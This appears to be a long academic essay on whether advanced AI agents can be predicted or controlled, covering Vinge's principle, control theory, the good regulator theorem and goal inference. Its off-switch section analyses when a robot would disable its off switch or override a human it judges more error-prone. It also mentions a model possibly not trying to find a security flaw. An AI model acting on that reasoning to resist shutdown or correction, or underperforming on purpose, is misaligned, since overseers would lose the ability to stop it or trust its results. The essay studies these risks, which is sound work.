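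Yudkowsky's everyday example is similar to the taxi ride to the station. A friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can predict where the drive will end more easily than the turns along the way. People usually predict where a planet will be by calculating forward from its current position, but Yudkowsky doesn't even need to know where the drive starts. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

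Several readers were unimpressed, and two gave examples of objects that have no goals but whose outcomes can still be foreseen. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another, commenting on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later reposting of the essay, said that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but everyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads.

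The comparison with RandomBlue answers them. If we replace each coin toss with a random draw from our own forecast, we still get about half heads. Someone who knows the chance that the ball will go left or right at each bumper can calculate that it will reach the bottom. But if we replaced the friend's turns with random draws from the passenger's forecasts, the car would wander about the city. An ordinary thermostat passes this test too, since a heater that switched on at random, even for the right share of the day, would let the temperature drift. So the effect requires a process that selects actions for their results, but not much intelligence.

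People may know what a process selects for because they built it. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky explains that Deep Blue's programmers could be confident it would try to win because they understood how it searched through possible sequences of moves. Anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves has to rely on this kind of reasoning, because they must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

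There is no satisfactory general theory of when such approval is justified. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that standard Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, which removes the problem instead of solving it. Attempts at a better theory run into paradoxes. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning turns out to be inconsistent. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it tends to be consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it can always do it later. The positive results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above some threshold. Researchers can still be confident that Deep Blue will beat a novice, but they can't yet turn that kind of confidence into a proof about a new design.

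### Prediction without control

A novice playing against Stockfish, a modern chess program, can be almost certain of losing yet unable to prevent it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe Stockfish as forcing the game towards checkmate whatever the human tries, "short of turning Stockfish off".

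The novice's prediction that they will lose to Stockfish doesn't help them avoid losing, because it doesn't include how the loss will happen. To avoid losing, the novice would have to foresee how Stockfish will defeat each plan and choose one it can't defeat. Vinge's principle rules out this kind of foresight. As Stockfish gets stronger, the novice becomes more certain of losing and less able to prevent it.

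In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) says that a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. It is easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The off switch works because the program can only choose among chess moves.

### Predicting means without knowing ends

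Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can sometimes still predict part of its behaviour. If I see my neighbour preparing for a long drive, I can guess that she will fill the tank and take some money, even if I don't know where she is going. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because things like energy, information and continued operation are useful for almost any purpose.

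Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. Explorers who found metal pipes in it could guess that the builders needed something hard enough to keep its shape. Superconducting cables would suggest that the builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if nobody could tell what the electricity was for. According to Arbital, people may be more sure of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes bolder predictions. He expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expects economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if several agents compete.

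Yampolskiy himself says that final goals can be completely arbitrary, but he overstates the case in saying that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and in suggesting that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. In losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their pieces, it would be a mistake to expect good players to guard their queens. An agent that aimed only to shut itself down as soon as possible would have little use for more energy or a longer life. Deep Blue never tried to acquire more computers, however much they would have helped, because it considered only chess moves.

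The claim is more plausible for agents with demanding goals whose options include acquiring resources. Even then, it allows only rough predictions, since someone who expects an agent to seek energy doesn't know how it will get it or how much it will take. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes instrumental convergence as a premise and argues that if general-purpose AI agents do converge in this way, strongly optimising a goal slightly different from the intended one leads to loss of control. How bad this would be for people depends on what else the agents want.

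### Competence does not reveal the goal

An observer needs to know an agent's goal to predict more than an outline of the outcome, and that goal cannot be inferred from the agent's competence. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by distinguishing between an intelligent system's predictions, which are its own expectations about the world, and its steering, which is choosing actions that lead to some outcomes rather than others.

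They argue that there is an objective way to grade predictions. Suppose that an AI thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one. If trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever happened, it does better by exaggerating. An answer of 100% blue earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If the trainers use the logarithm of the probability instead, the average score for saying that blue has probability *q* is

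0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* is exactly 0.8. An AI that claims certainty and turns out to be wrong gets a score of minus infinity. The logarithm has another advantage, which is that the total score is the same whether trainers ask about the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other.

Under this rule, systems that start with the same information and get better at predicting will tend to give the same answers, because there is only one reality to check the answers against. Any system that predicts a webcam's view well will predict a blue, grey or black sky, not a plaid one. If it still makes mistakes, more data and computing power may fix them.

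Nothing similar pushes agents towards the same goals. Two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they summarise as saying that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. Experience can correct the beliefs, but the theorem allows any utility function, so they conclude that agents converge on accurate beliefs but not on goals.

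They add two qualifications. First, real systems don't have separate modules for prediction and steering, because good prediction takes planning. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to design experiments and may have to find stronger magnets. Second, some strategies for steering may be objectively good. An instructor, for example, can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. This allows for instrumental convergence, since agents with different goals can use the same methods.

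The argument shows that a highly competent agent could have almost any goal, but not that all goals are equally likely, since agents get their goals from somewhere. Bostrom suggested that people might predict the distant future by working out which values the creators of superintelligence will hold, because those creators should be able to influence its values. That would reduce the possibilities to a fairly small number, but only if developers can reliably give an agent the values they intend. More training on prediction would not by itself give an agent those values.

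### Very simple and poorly understood domains

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to games that people can play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, even the most intelligent player can't do better than a draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and that person can list every move the player might make. Extra competence therefore barely changes the moves or the result.

Yudkowsky warns that a game is only this simple if the player can't act outside it. He imagines an AI that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An analysis of every possible game of noughts and crosses would not cover this. The example is far-fetched, but it is a fair warning against inferring from a simple task that the agent has few options.

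When people don't fully know the rules of a domain, they can have the opposite difficulty, which is seeing an action without being able to foresee its outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, people in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. They would not have understood a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. In chess, by contrast, a weak player can often follow a brilliant move once someone explains it, because the player already knows all the rules.

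An eleventh-century householder who trusted the engineer could still have predicted that the house would be cool. But they could not have predicted what the engineer would be unable to do, or what else the machine might do. An observer in this position may know the agent's goal but be unable to judge whether the agent can achieve it.

How serious this is depends on the domain. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues more generally that a superintelligence would be subject to the same physical laws as people and probably wouldn't overturn the known ones, so its inventions might look partly familiar. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often been surprised by new ways to exploit it, so we can't be as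 confident about what an agent couldn't persuade someone to do.

### Whether "it wants to win" is already a prediction

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the AlphaGo argument because anyone who says that each move will bring the program closer to winning is already predicting where its moves lead. They are right, and Yudkowsky can agree, since on his account believing that Kasparov is the better player is itself a prediction about how the game will end. Nobody in this dispute thinks that people can do without prediction.

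The reply is that predicting the outcome takes far less work than predicting the actions. With 20 options at each turn, there are about ten trillion ways to play just the first ten moves, counting both sides. Someone who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win and is much stronger than its opponent can predict a win without considering any of them. Similarly, the passenger's prediction would be the same, and just as easy, if the friend lived on the other side of the city. Under Vinge's principle, detailed prediction gets harder as agents improve, but this kind of prediction remains possible.

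Predicting the outcome is easy once the goal is known, but finding out the goal may be hard. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had designed the search, and the passenger knows the driver's goal because they are friends. Developers of a trained neural network have no comparable source of knowledge if Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about how little its training objective reveals. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a written goal would be enough, so the two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to find out the goal.

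How much people need to know about an agent's goals also depends on how much they want to predict. The passenger who knows that the car will reach the airport doesn't know whether the driver will speed past a school on the way. To predict that, the passenger has to know what the driver cares about besides catching the flight.

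## The view that correction can replace foresight

A passenger may not need to predict whether the driver will speed past a school. If the passenger can see the speedometer and the driver listens, the passenger can wait until the car is going too fast and then ask him to slow down. Wiener and later cyberneticists studied this kind of control, in which a controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

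Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that research on AI alignment should make much more use of the mathematics that engineers have developed for this purpose. One branch, stochastic control, assumes that random disturbances make exact forecasts impossible, so it aims for good results on average or a high probability of staying within set limits. Perrier thinks this is more practical than an absolute guarantee for systems as random as language models. It also comes close to what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for, a prediction with a known margin of error, if the engineers have described the system and its disturbances correctly.

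### Controllability and observability

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave exact definitions of two properties that controllers rely on. They are simplest for a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the controller's input:

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*),  *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*).

Here *x*(*t*) is a list of *n* numbers that describe the system at step *t*, *u*(*t*) is the input the controller chooses, and *y*(*t*) is what the controller can measure. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed tables of weights. *A* describes how the state changes without input, *B* how inputs change it, and *C* which aspects of it the controller can measure.

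The system is controllable, meaning that a finite series of inputs can take it from any state to any other, exactly when the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *n*, which means that its columns point in *n* independent directions. *B* contains the changes that an input makes at once, *AB* the changes it makes one step later, and so on. The system is observable if someone who knows the inputs can work out the starting state from a finite series of measurements. This is true exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another has rank *n*.

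The state of a cart on a frictionless rail is its position and speed, and its motor can directly change only the speed. The cart is still controllable, because a change in speed becomes a change in position one step later, so two pushes can bring it to any position at any speed. It is also observable if the operator can see its position, since the speed can be calculated from two successive positions. With only a speedometer, the cart is not observable, because the operator can't work out where it started from any series of speeds.

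Controllability and observability are both different from predictability. *A*, *B* and *C* don't describe random disturbances, so the cart still passes both tests on a windy day, even though the operator can then only aim for a position and not hit it exactly. People can predict an eclipse, but it fails the test for controllability because they have no input that affects it.

But to use these properties, an operator has to know *A* and *B* at least roughly, and so be able to predict how the system would respond to each input. This conditional prediction is much easier than forecasting where the wind will blow the cart, but correction does not work without it.

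### When correction comes late

Imagine a boat that is trying to follow a straight line. Its distance from the line, in metres, changes according to

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*),

where *u* is the helmsman's correction and *w* is a gust of wind. The boat starts on the line, so *x*(0) = 0. The gusts are independent of one another, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Nobody can forecast them.

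If the helmsman does nothing, the variances of the independent gusts add up. After 100 steps the variance of the boat's position is 100, so its standard deviation, which measures how far the boat typically strays, is 10 metres. If the helmsman instead sees the boat's position and steers back by the same amount, so that *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t*), this cancels everything except the latest gust without any forecasting. The standard deviation then stays at 1 metre, however many steps pass.

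Suppose that the position readings arrive one step late and the helmsman follows the same rule, so that *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t*−1). A single gust of 1 metre puts the boat 1 metre off the line, where it stays for another step before returning to 0. The helmsman, still reacting to an old reading, then pushes the boat to −1, where it stays for another step before returning to 0. Without further gusts, this cycle would repeat forever. After 100 steps, 67 of the 100 gusts are still displacing the boat by their full size in one direction or the other, so the spread is √67, or about 8.2 metres, not much less than the 10 metres it would be with no correction.

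The helmsman can do much better with the same late readings by using a model of the boat. The helmsman adds the correction made since the last reading to the old position, then steers by this estimate of the present position. The only errors left come from the gust that struck after the reading and the gust that strikes during the correction. Their combined spread is √2, or about 1.4 metres.

With readings that are *d* steps old, the smallest achievable spread is √(*d* + 1) metres. If the readings are 99 steps old, this is 10 metres, the same as the spread after 100 steps with no correction at all. The later correction comes, the more prediction is needed, but no model can compensate for gusts that have not yet affected a reading.

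A cruder remedy is to react more gently. A helmsman who corrects by half of the old reading, without estimating the present position, keeps the spread to about 1.55 metres, which is nearly as good as using the model. But whoever chose the fraction had to know that the readings were late and how strongly the rudder acts, so the designer has done some of the predicting in place of the helmsman. Knowing which way the rudder acts matters even more. If someone had connected it backwards, a helmsman who followed the original rule would double the boat's error at every step, even with perfect readings.

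Even with perfect readings, the boat must drift before the helmsman can respond. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive. They contrast it with regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. If a cow's blood gets colder, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when an experimenter blows icy air at the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold air before its blood cools. A helmsman who saw each gust coming across the water could likewise cancel it completely. So Conant and Ashby thought correction was worse than foresight, though the foresight they had in mind was short-range and came from better sensors.

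The size of the remaining error matters most when some errors are irreversible. Suppose there are rocks 3 metres from the line on both sides and the gusts follow a normal distribution. The helmsman with perfect readings will be within 1 metre of the line about two-thirds of the time, but has roughly a one in four chance of hitting the rocks within 100 steps. This is why Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider an off switch a substitute for prediction. People can rely on correction only if they have reason to believe that no single error will be too large to undo.

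Perrier describes a toy model of AI training that has the same form as the boat example. The state is the network's weights, the input is the update that developers apply, and the disturbance comes from the random choice of training examples. A score for the network's behaviour, such as a toxicity score, is a weighted sum of the network's weights plus some noise. Developers who know the formula for this sum can keep the score near a target, as the helmsman keeps the boat on its line. Assuming they know the formula is a large assumption, because developers of a real network don't know how its weights combine to produce behaviour, even though they can read and change every weight, which is more access than most engineers have to their systems.

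### Requisite variety

A helmsman could not keep up with the wind if the rudder moved the boat only 10 centimetres at a time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a two-player game to study how large a controller's range of responses has to be. One player, *D*, represents the disturbance and picks a row of the table below. The other, *R*, represents the regulator and picks a column after seeing the row. *R* wins if the letter where the row and column meet is an *a*.

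| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

*R* can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. *R* could force a *b* or a *c* just as easily. *R* doesn't need to predict *D*'s move, because *D* plays first, but does need to know the table.

If *R* had only one column to choose from, *D* would decide the outcome. In general, suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Then each column can supply a given outcome for only one row. With *c* columns, *R* can get the same outcome in at most *c* rows, so if there are *r* rows, *R* has to accept at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine rows and three columns, for example, *R* can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than three. If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law of requisite variety is

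*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

This is a fact about how one can arrange letters in a table. As Ashby points out, it does not depend on experiment, so no new device could overturn it.

If no outcome appears twice in a column, which means that every disturbance calls for a different response, the law seems to imply that people can't control an agent that has more possible actions than they have responses. Ashby relaxes this condition by considering tables in which each outcome appears *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by log *k*. He contrasts a fencer without armour, who has to parry each thrust differently, with a tortoise, whose shell deals with bites and blows alike. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* concludes that the popular version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the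 disturbances, is not true in general. A bacterium has only two responses, moving at random more often or less often, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

An operator can use an off switch without predicting what an agent will do. Pressing the switch on a chess program has the same result whichever of a billion positions the program was considering. The switch loses this advantage if the effects of stopping depend on the situation, as they do for a car on a motorway, or if the agent can disable the switch.

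### Whether a controller needs a model

*R* has to know the table, and the helmsman who gets his readings late steers better with a model of the boat. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum appeal to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which is supposed to establish a general rule of this kind.

In the theorem, a system is in some state *S*, the regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

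*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

as small as possible. Entropy is low when the same few outcomes occur nearly all the time. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two different actions, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already more common, so it would not have been optimal after all. Any actions it chooses in the same state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it might as well always choose one of them. The simplest optimal regulator thus has a fixed action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

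This is much less than their paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they will be unnecessarily complex. The theorem also measures success only by how constant the outcomes are, so a heating system that reliably kept a house at 60°C would count as optimal.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has direct access to the system's state. A device that copied its input to its output would then qualify as a model, however complicated the system was. If the regulator has to infer the state from other evidence, a version of the theorem still holds, but it shows only that the best regulator behaves *as if* it had worked out the state first, not that it contains anything that represents the state.

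Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, it must receive information in stages and carry some of it forward, but as little as possible, and later information must be able to change which decision it faces. A nurse writing a handover note at the end of a night shift is in roughly this position. If she doesn't know which question the doctor will have to answer in the morning, the shortest note that is sure to be good enough has to contain everything she has learned about the patient's condition. In Wentworth's version, the stored information is equivalent to the probabilities the regulator should give to each possible state of the system.

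Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but only by weakening what "model" means. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors receive new information. These beliefs depend partly on the observer, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and another observer might attribute different ones. They may also be trivial. If a heater that never switches off happens to keep a room comfortable in the local climate, an observer could attribute to it a single belief that never changes.

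None of these theorems sets a minimum size for a model in terms of the system's complexity, so they don't support Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that only something about as complex as an advanced AI could control it. What a controller has to know also depends on how early and how accurately it can observe what it needs to correct.

### Four conditions for control

Control engineers usually take the goal as given and ask how to achieve it. Chin and colleagues, who are interested in whether people can get the results they choose, include the choice of goal and arrive at four conditions for being in control:

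1. People can set plausible goals, and can change them when they fail or stop being useful.
2. They have a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
3. They have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of any subsystems are sufficiently aligned with the overall goal.

Chin and colleagues illustrate variety with a thermostat. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A strong heater set never to run at full power has less effective variety than its hardware allows. By the same reasoning, a company whose managers would never dare to press its off switch has less control than it appears to.

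For the control loop, they rely on Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. The theorem doesn't establish this, for the reasons above. The example of the boat with the reversed rudder is better support for a weaker claim, that people who intervene need at least a rough idea of what their interventions will do.

The condition on subsystems differs in kind from the others because some subsystems have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that employs drivers. The company sets routes and offers bonuses, and can then rely on the parcels arriving without steering the lorries, deciding how to carry each parcel or predicting how any driver will handle a junction. This works only if the drivers' goals agree with the company's where they affect deliveries. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter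 to the company if he practises at home.

This alignment often trades off against requisite variety. If the company gives its drivers more discretion, they can deal with a closed road by themselves, but they also have more ways to act against the company's interests. Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody has absolute control, partly because delegating a task means giving up some power over how it is done. They still think control is possible, and compare it to the way a shepherd can move a flock with a dog's help without directing every sheep.

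### The off-switch game

Unlike a boat, an AI agent might change its behaviour when it foresees a correction that would affect whether it achieves its goal. The effect of an intervention, which *B* represents in a linear system, would then depend partly on that goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case. A robot's goal is to benefit a particular human, but it doesn't know how much an action it is considering would benefit her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. She can't write down all her preferences in advance, but she can tell whether this action would be good for her.

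Suppose that the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to her and a probability of 0.4 of being worth −10. The expected values are:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 4 compared with acting, which is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true for the same reason that looking at free information before making a decision never hurts on average.

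The argument depends on her decision being informative. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would have an expected value of only 1, which is worse than acting. An agent that regards the off switch as a hazard like lightning therefore has a reason to disable it.

Certainty removes the incentive to defer. If the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. It then prefers to act if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake.

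Human error also weakens the incentive when the robot is uncertain. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If she is wrong 10% of the time, this is 5, and the robot still defers. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is 2, and the robot has no reason to prefer deferring to acting. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* above one half of being good, it prefers deferring only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, it defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure that an action is good would override someone who makes mistakes 2% of the time.

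This rule assumes that the possible gain and loss are equal. If the action had a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm instead of 10, the same robot would defer to the same person, because her ability to prevent a rare disaster would outweigh her occasional mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the benefit follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

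Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as the action gets better for her, and P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track her interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is right to think it knows better than its passenger. But the same reasoning is dangerous if a robot overestimates its judgement, and it is uncomfortable even if the robot is right. As agents become more capable, there will be more questions on which people are more likely than the agent to be wrong, and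 an agent that reasoned this way would have less reason to let people stop it.

Designers can't solve this simply by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want will ask permission for everything and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra deference reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

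In the model, the human is also the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would expect to get 6, the same as by deferring, without the risk of her making a mistake.

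### Control depends partly on the agent's goals

In the game, the robot defers because it wants to benefit the human and treats her decision as evidence about how to do so. Suppose instead that it only wants to complete the action, which is worth 10 to it regardless of the effect on her. If she would allow the action with probability 0.6, deferring is worth 6 to the robot and acting is worth 10. It then has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

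Another way to remove this motive, proposed by Soares and colleagues in 2015, is to adjust an agent's utility function so that it is indifferent to being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at best this makes the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, so it has no positive reason to keep the switch working.

People can also try to make the agent's motives irrelevant by putting the switch beyond its reach, as it is for a chess program. Control over an agent therefore depends partly on its goals and partly on what it can do. The more ways an agent has to affect the world, the harder it is to be sure it can't reach the switch, and the more people have to rely on its willingness to accept correction.

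People who rely on correction don't need to predict the agent's actions, or even to know most of its goals. But they need to know whether it will accept correction, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can fairly say that this is a prediction about the agent's goals. It is a narrower prediction than the one they ask for, because an operator could be confident that an agent will stop when told to without knowing what it would do if left alone.

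In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (May 2026), Li, Feng and Sun argue that controllability should be a separate objective from alignment. By controllability they mean that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it is running, and that it remains useful when they don't intervene. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of control over an agent than to Kalman's. They argue that training may give a system a preference for safe behaviour without ensuring that it yields to someone with the authority to stop it. Their main result is that existing safety measures make AI agents somewhat safer but often fail to give people dependable control over them.

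This is good evidence that making a system behave better on average doesn't necessarily give developers control over it. It doesn't settle whether the two properties are distinct in principle. Someone who counts willingness to accept correction as part of alignment would call the same failures alignment failures, and the robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because its goal is to benefit the human. But the game also supports Li and colleagues, because the robot that is 99% sure has the same goal and would still override her.

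A long record of deference would not necessarily reveal in advance whether a robot will stop deferring when it becomes more confident. A robot that always defers and one that stops once it is 99% sure of its judgement would both defer in a hundred cases where they were 60% sure. Someone who saw only those cases might conclude that either robot accepts correction.

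## Whether goals can be inferred from behaviour

All three views require knowing something about an agent's goals, even if only whether the agent will accept correction. Behaviour is the most obvious evidence. As with the two deferring robots, however, the same behaviour often fits several different goals or beliefs, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

Suppose a father always loses at chess to his young daughter. He may be a bad player who wants to win, or a good player who wants her to win. Anyone who has watched them can predict that he will lose tomorrow. But to predict whether he would still lose after taking chess lessons, we would have to know which explanation is right.

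### Separating goals from skill

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe an agent as a pair. One part is a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The other is a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation:

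*p*(*R*) = π.

The proof is framed around whether an AI could learn what a person wants by watching her, but it applies to any agent. It assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, and so can predict every action. Even then, every reward function *R* is compatible with what the observer knows, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π.

For example, three different pairs describe someone who orders tea every morning and never coffee:

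| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Always choose tea | 0 | 0 |

The top row is a rational agent, and the middle row is a perfectly irrational agent with the opposite reward. All three pairs predict that the agent will order tea every morning forever. They differ only in what they predict would happen if someone changed the planner. If each agent began to choose the option with the highest reward, the top agent would keep ordering tea, the middle one would switch to coffee, and the bottom one would have no reason to prefer either. An observer can therefore predict an agent's behaviour perfectly without understanding the agent.

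Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither what a rational agent does nor what it prefers. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a rational agent in enough different environments. More environments don't help here, because the observer doesn't know whether the agent is rational. An AI that tried to serve a person while knowing nothing about her planner could not rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

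Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short extra instruction can turn any pair that fits the behaviour into the opposite pair, by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and making the planner do the reverse of what it did, so the opposite pair is never much more complex. Pairs like the one in the bottom row are never much more complex either, since a program that can produce the original pair can also work out the policy and copy it.

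They also argue, less formally, that any description of a person that others would find reasonable is much more complex than these artificial pairs. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker, and they call it a conjecture. A reasonable description might be very long and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated. However, the argument about the minus sign doesn't depend on the conjecture.

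How much the minus sign matters depends on why we want to know the goal. A program that minimises a quantity does what it would do if it maximised the negative of that quantity, and most people would say it aims for a low quantity either way. If a goal is whatever an agent's choices are selected for, the top two rows describe the same goal, which is tea. This part of the ambiguity is mostly harmless for predicting an AI, but it is serious for an AI meant to help people, because people are often wrong about how to get what they want.

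The problem of inferring goals from behaviour is also serious when an AI fails at a task. A model that doesn't find a security flaw may be unable to find it or may not be trying, just as a father who loses at chess may have been outplayed or may have let his opponent win. Success is more informative, because lack of skill can explain a loss but not regular wins against grandmasters.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer goals from behaviour, observers need what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what other people want. Dennett's intentional stance relies on the strong assumption that the system is well designed for its goals.

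### Separating goals from beliefs

Even if an agent is competent and we know its goal, its behaviour in a new situation depends on what it believes its actions would cause there. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can infer about that behaviour from the agent's past behaviour. They represent the agent's beliefs as a causal world model, which gives the probable results of each action and of changes to the environment. In a summary of their results, they note that agents that can adapt to a large enough range of changes do learn such models, which makes this assumption less demanding than it sounds.

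They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in the environment where it trained. For every action *d* that it could take,

*P̂*(*V* | do *d*) = *P*(*V* | do *d*).

Here *V* is the set of variables the observer records, *P* gives their real probabilities when the agent takes the action, and *P̂* gives the agent's own probabilities. In other words, the agent is right about what its actions do in the training environment, which may be a reasonable assumption if it learned there by trial and error. Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer can see how much utility each action produced.

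In the training environment, an observer can predict such an agent by working out which action does best. Prediction is harder after a distribution shift, when the agent meets situations that differ from those it trained in. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can prove that there is at least one action it won't take after the shift, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous action.

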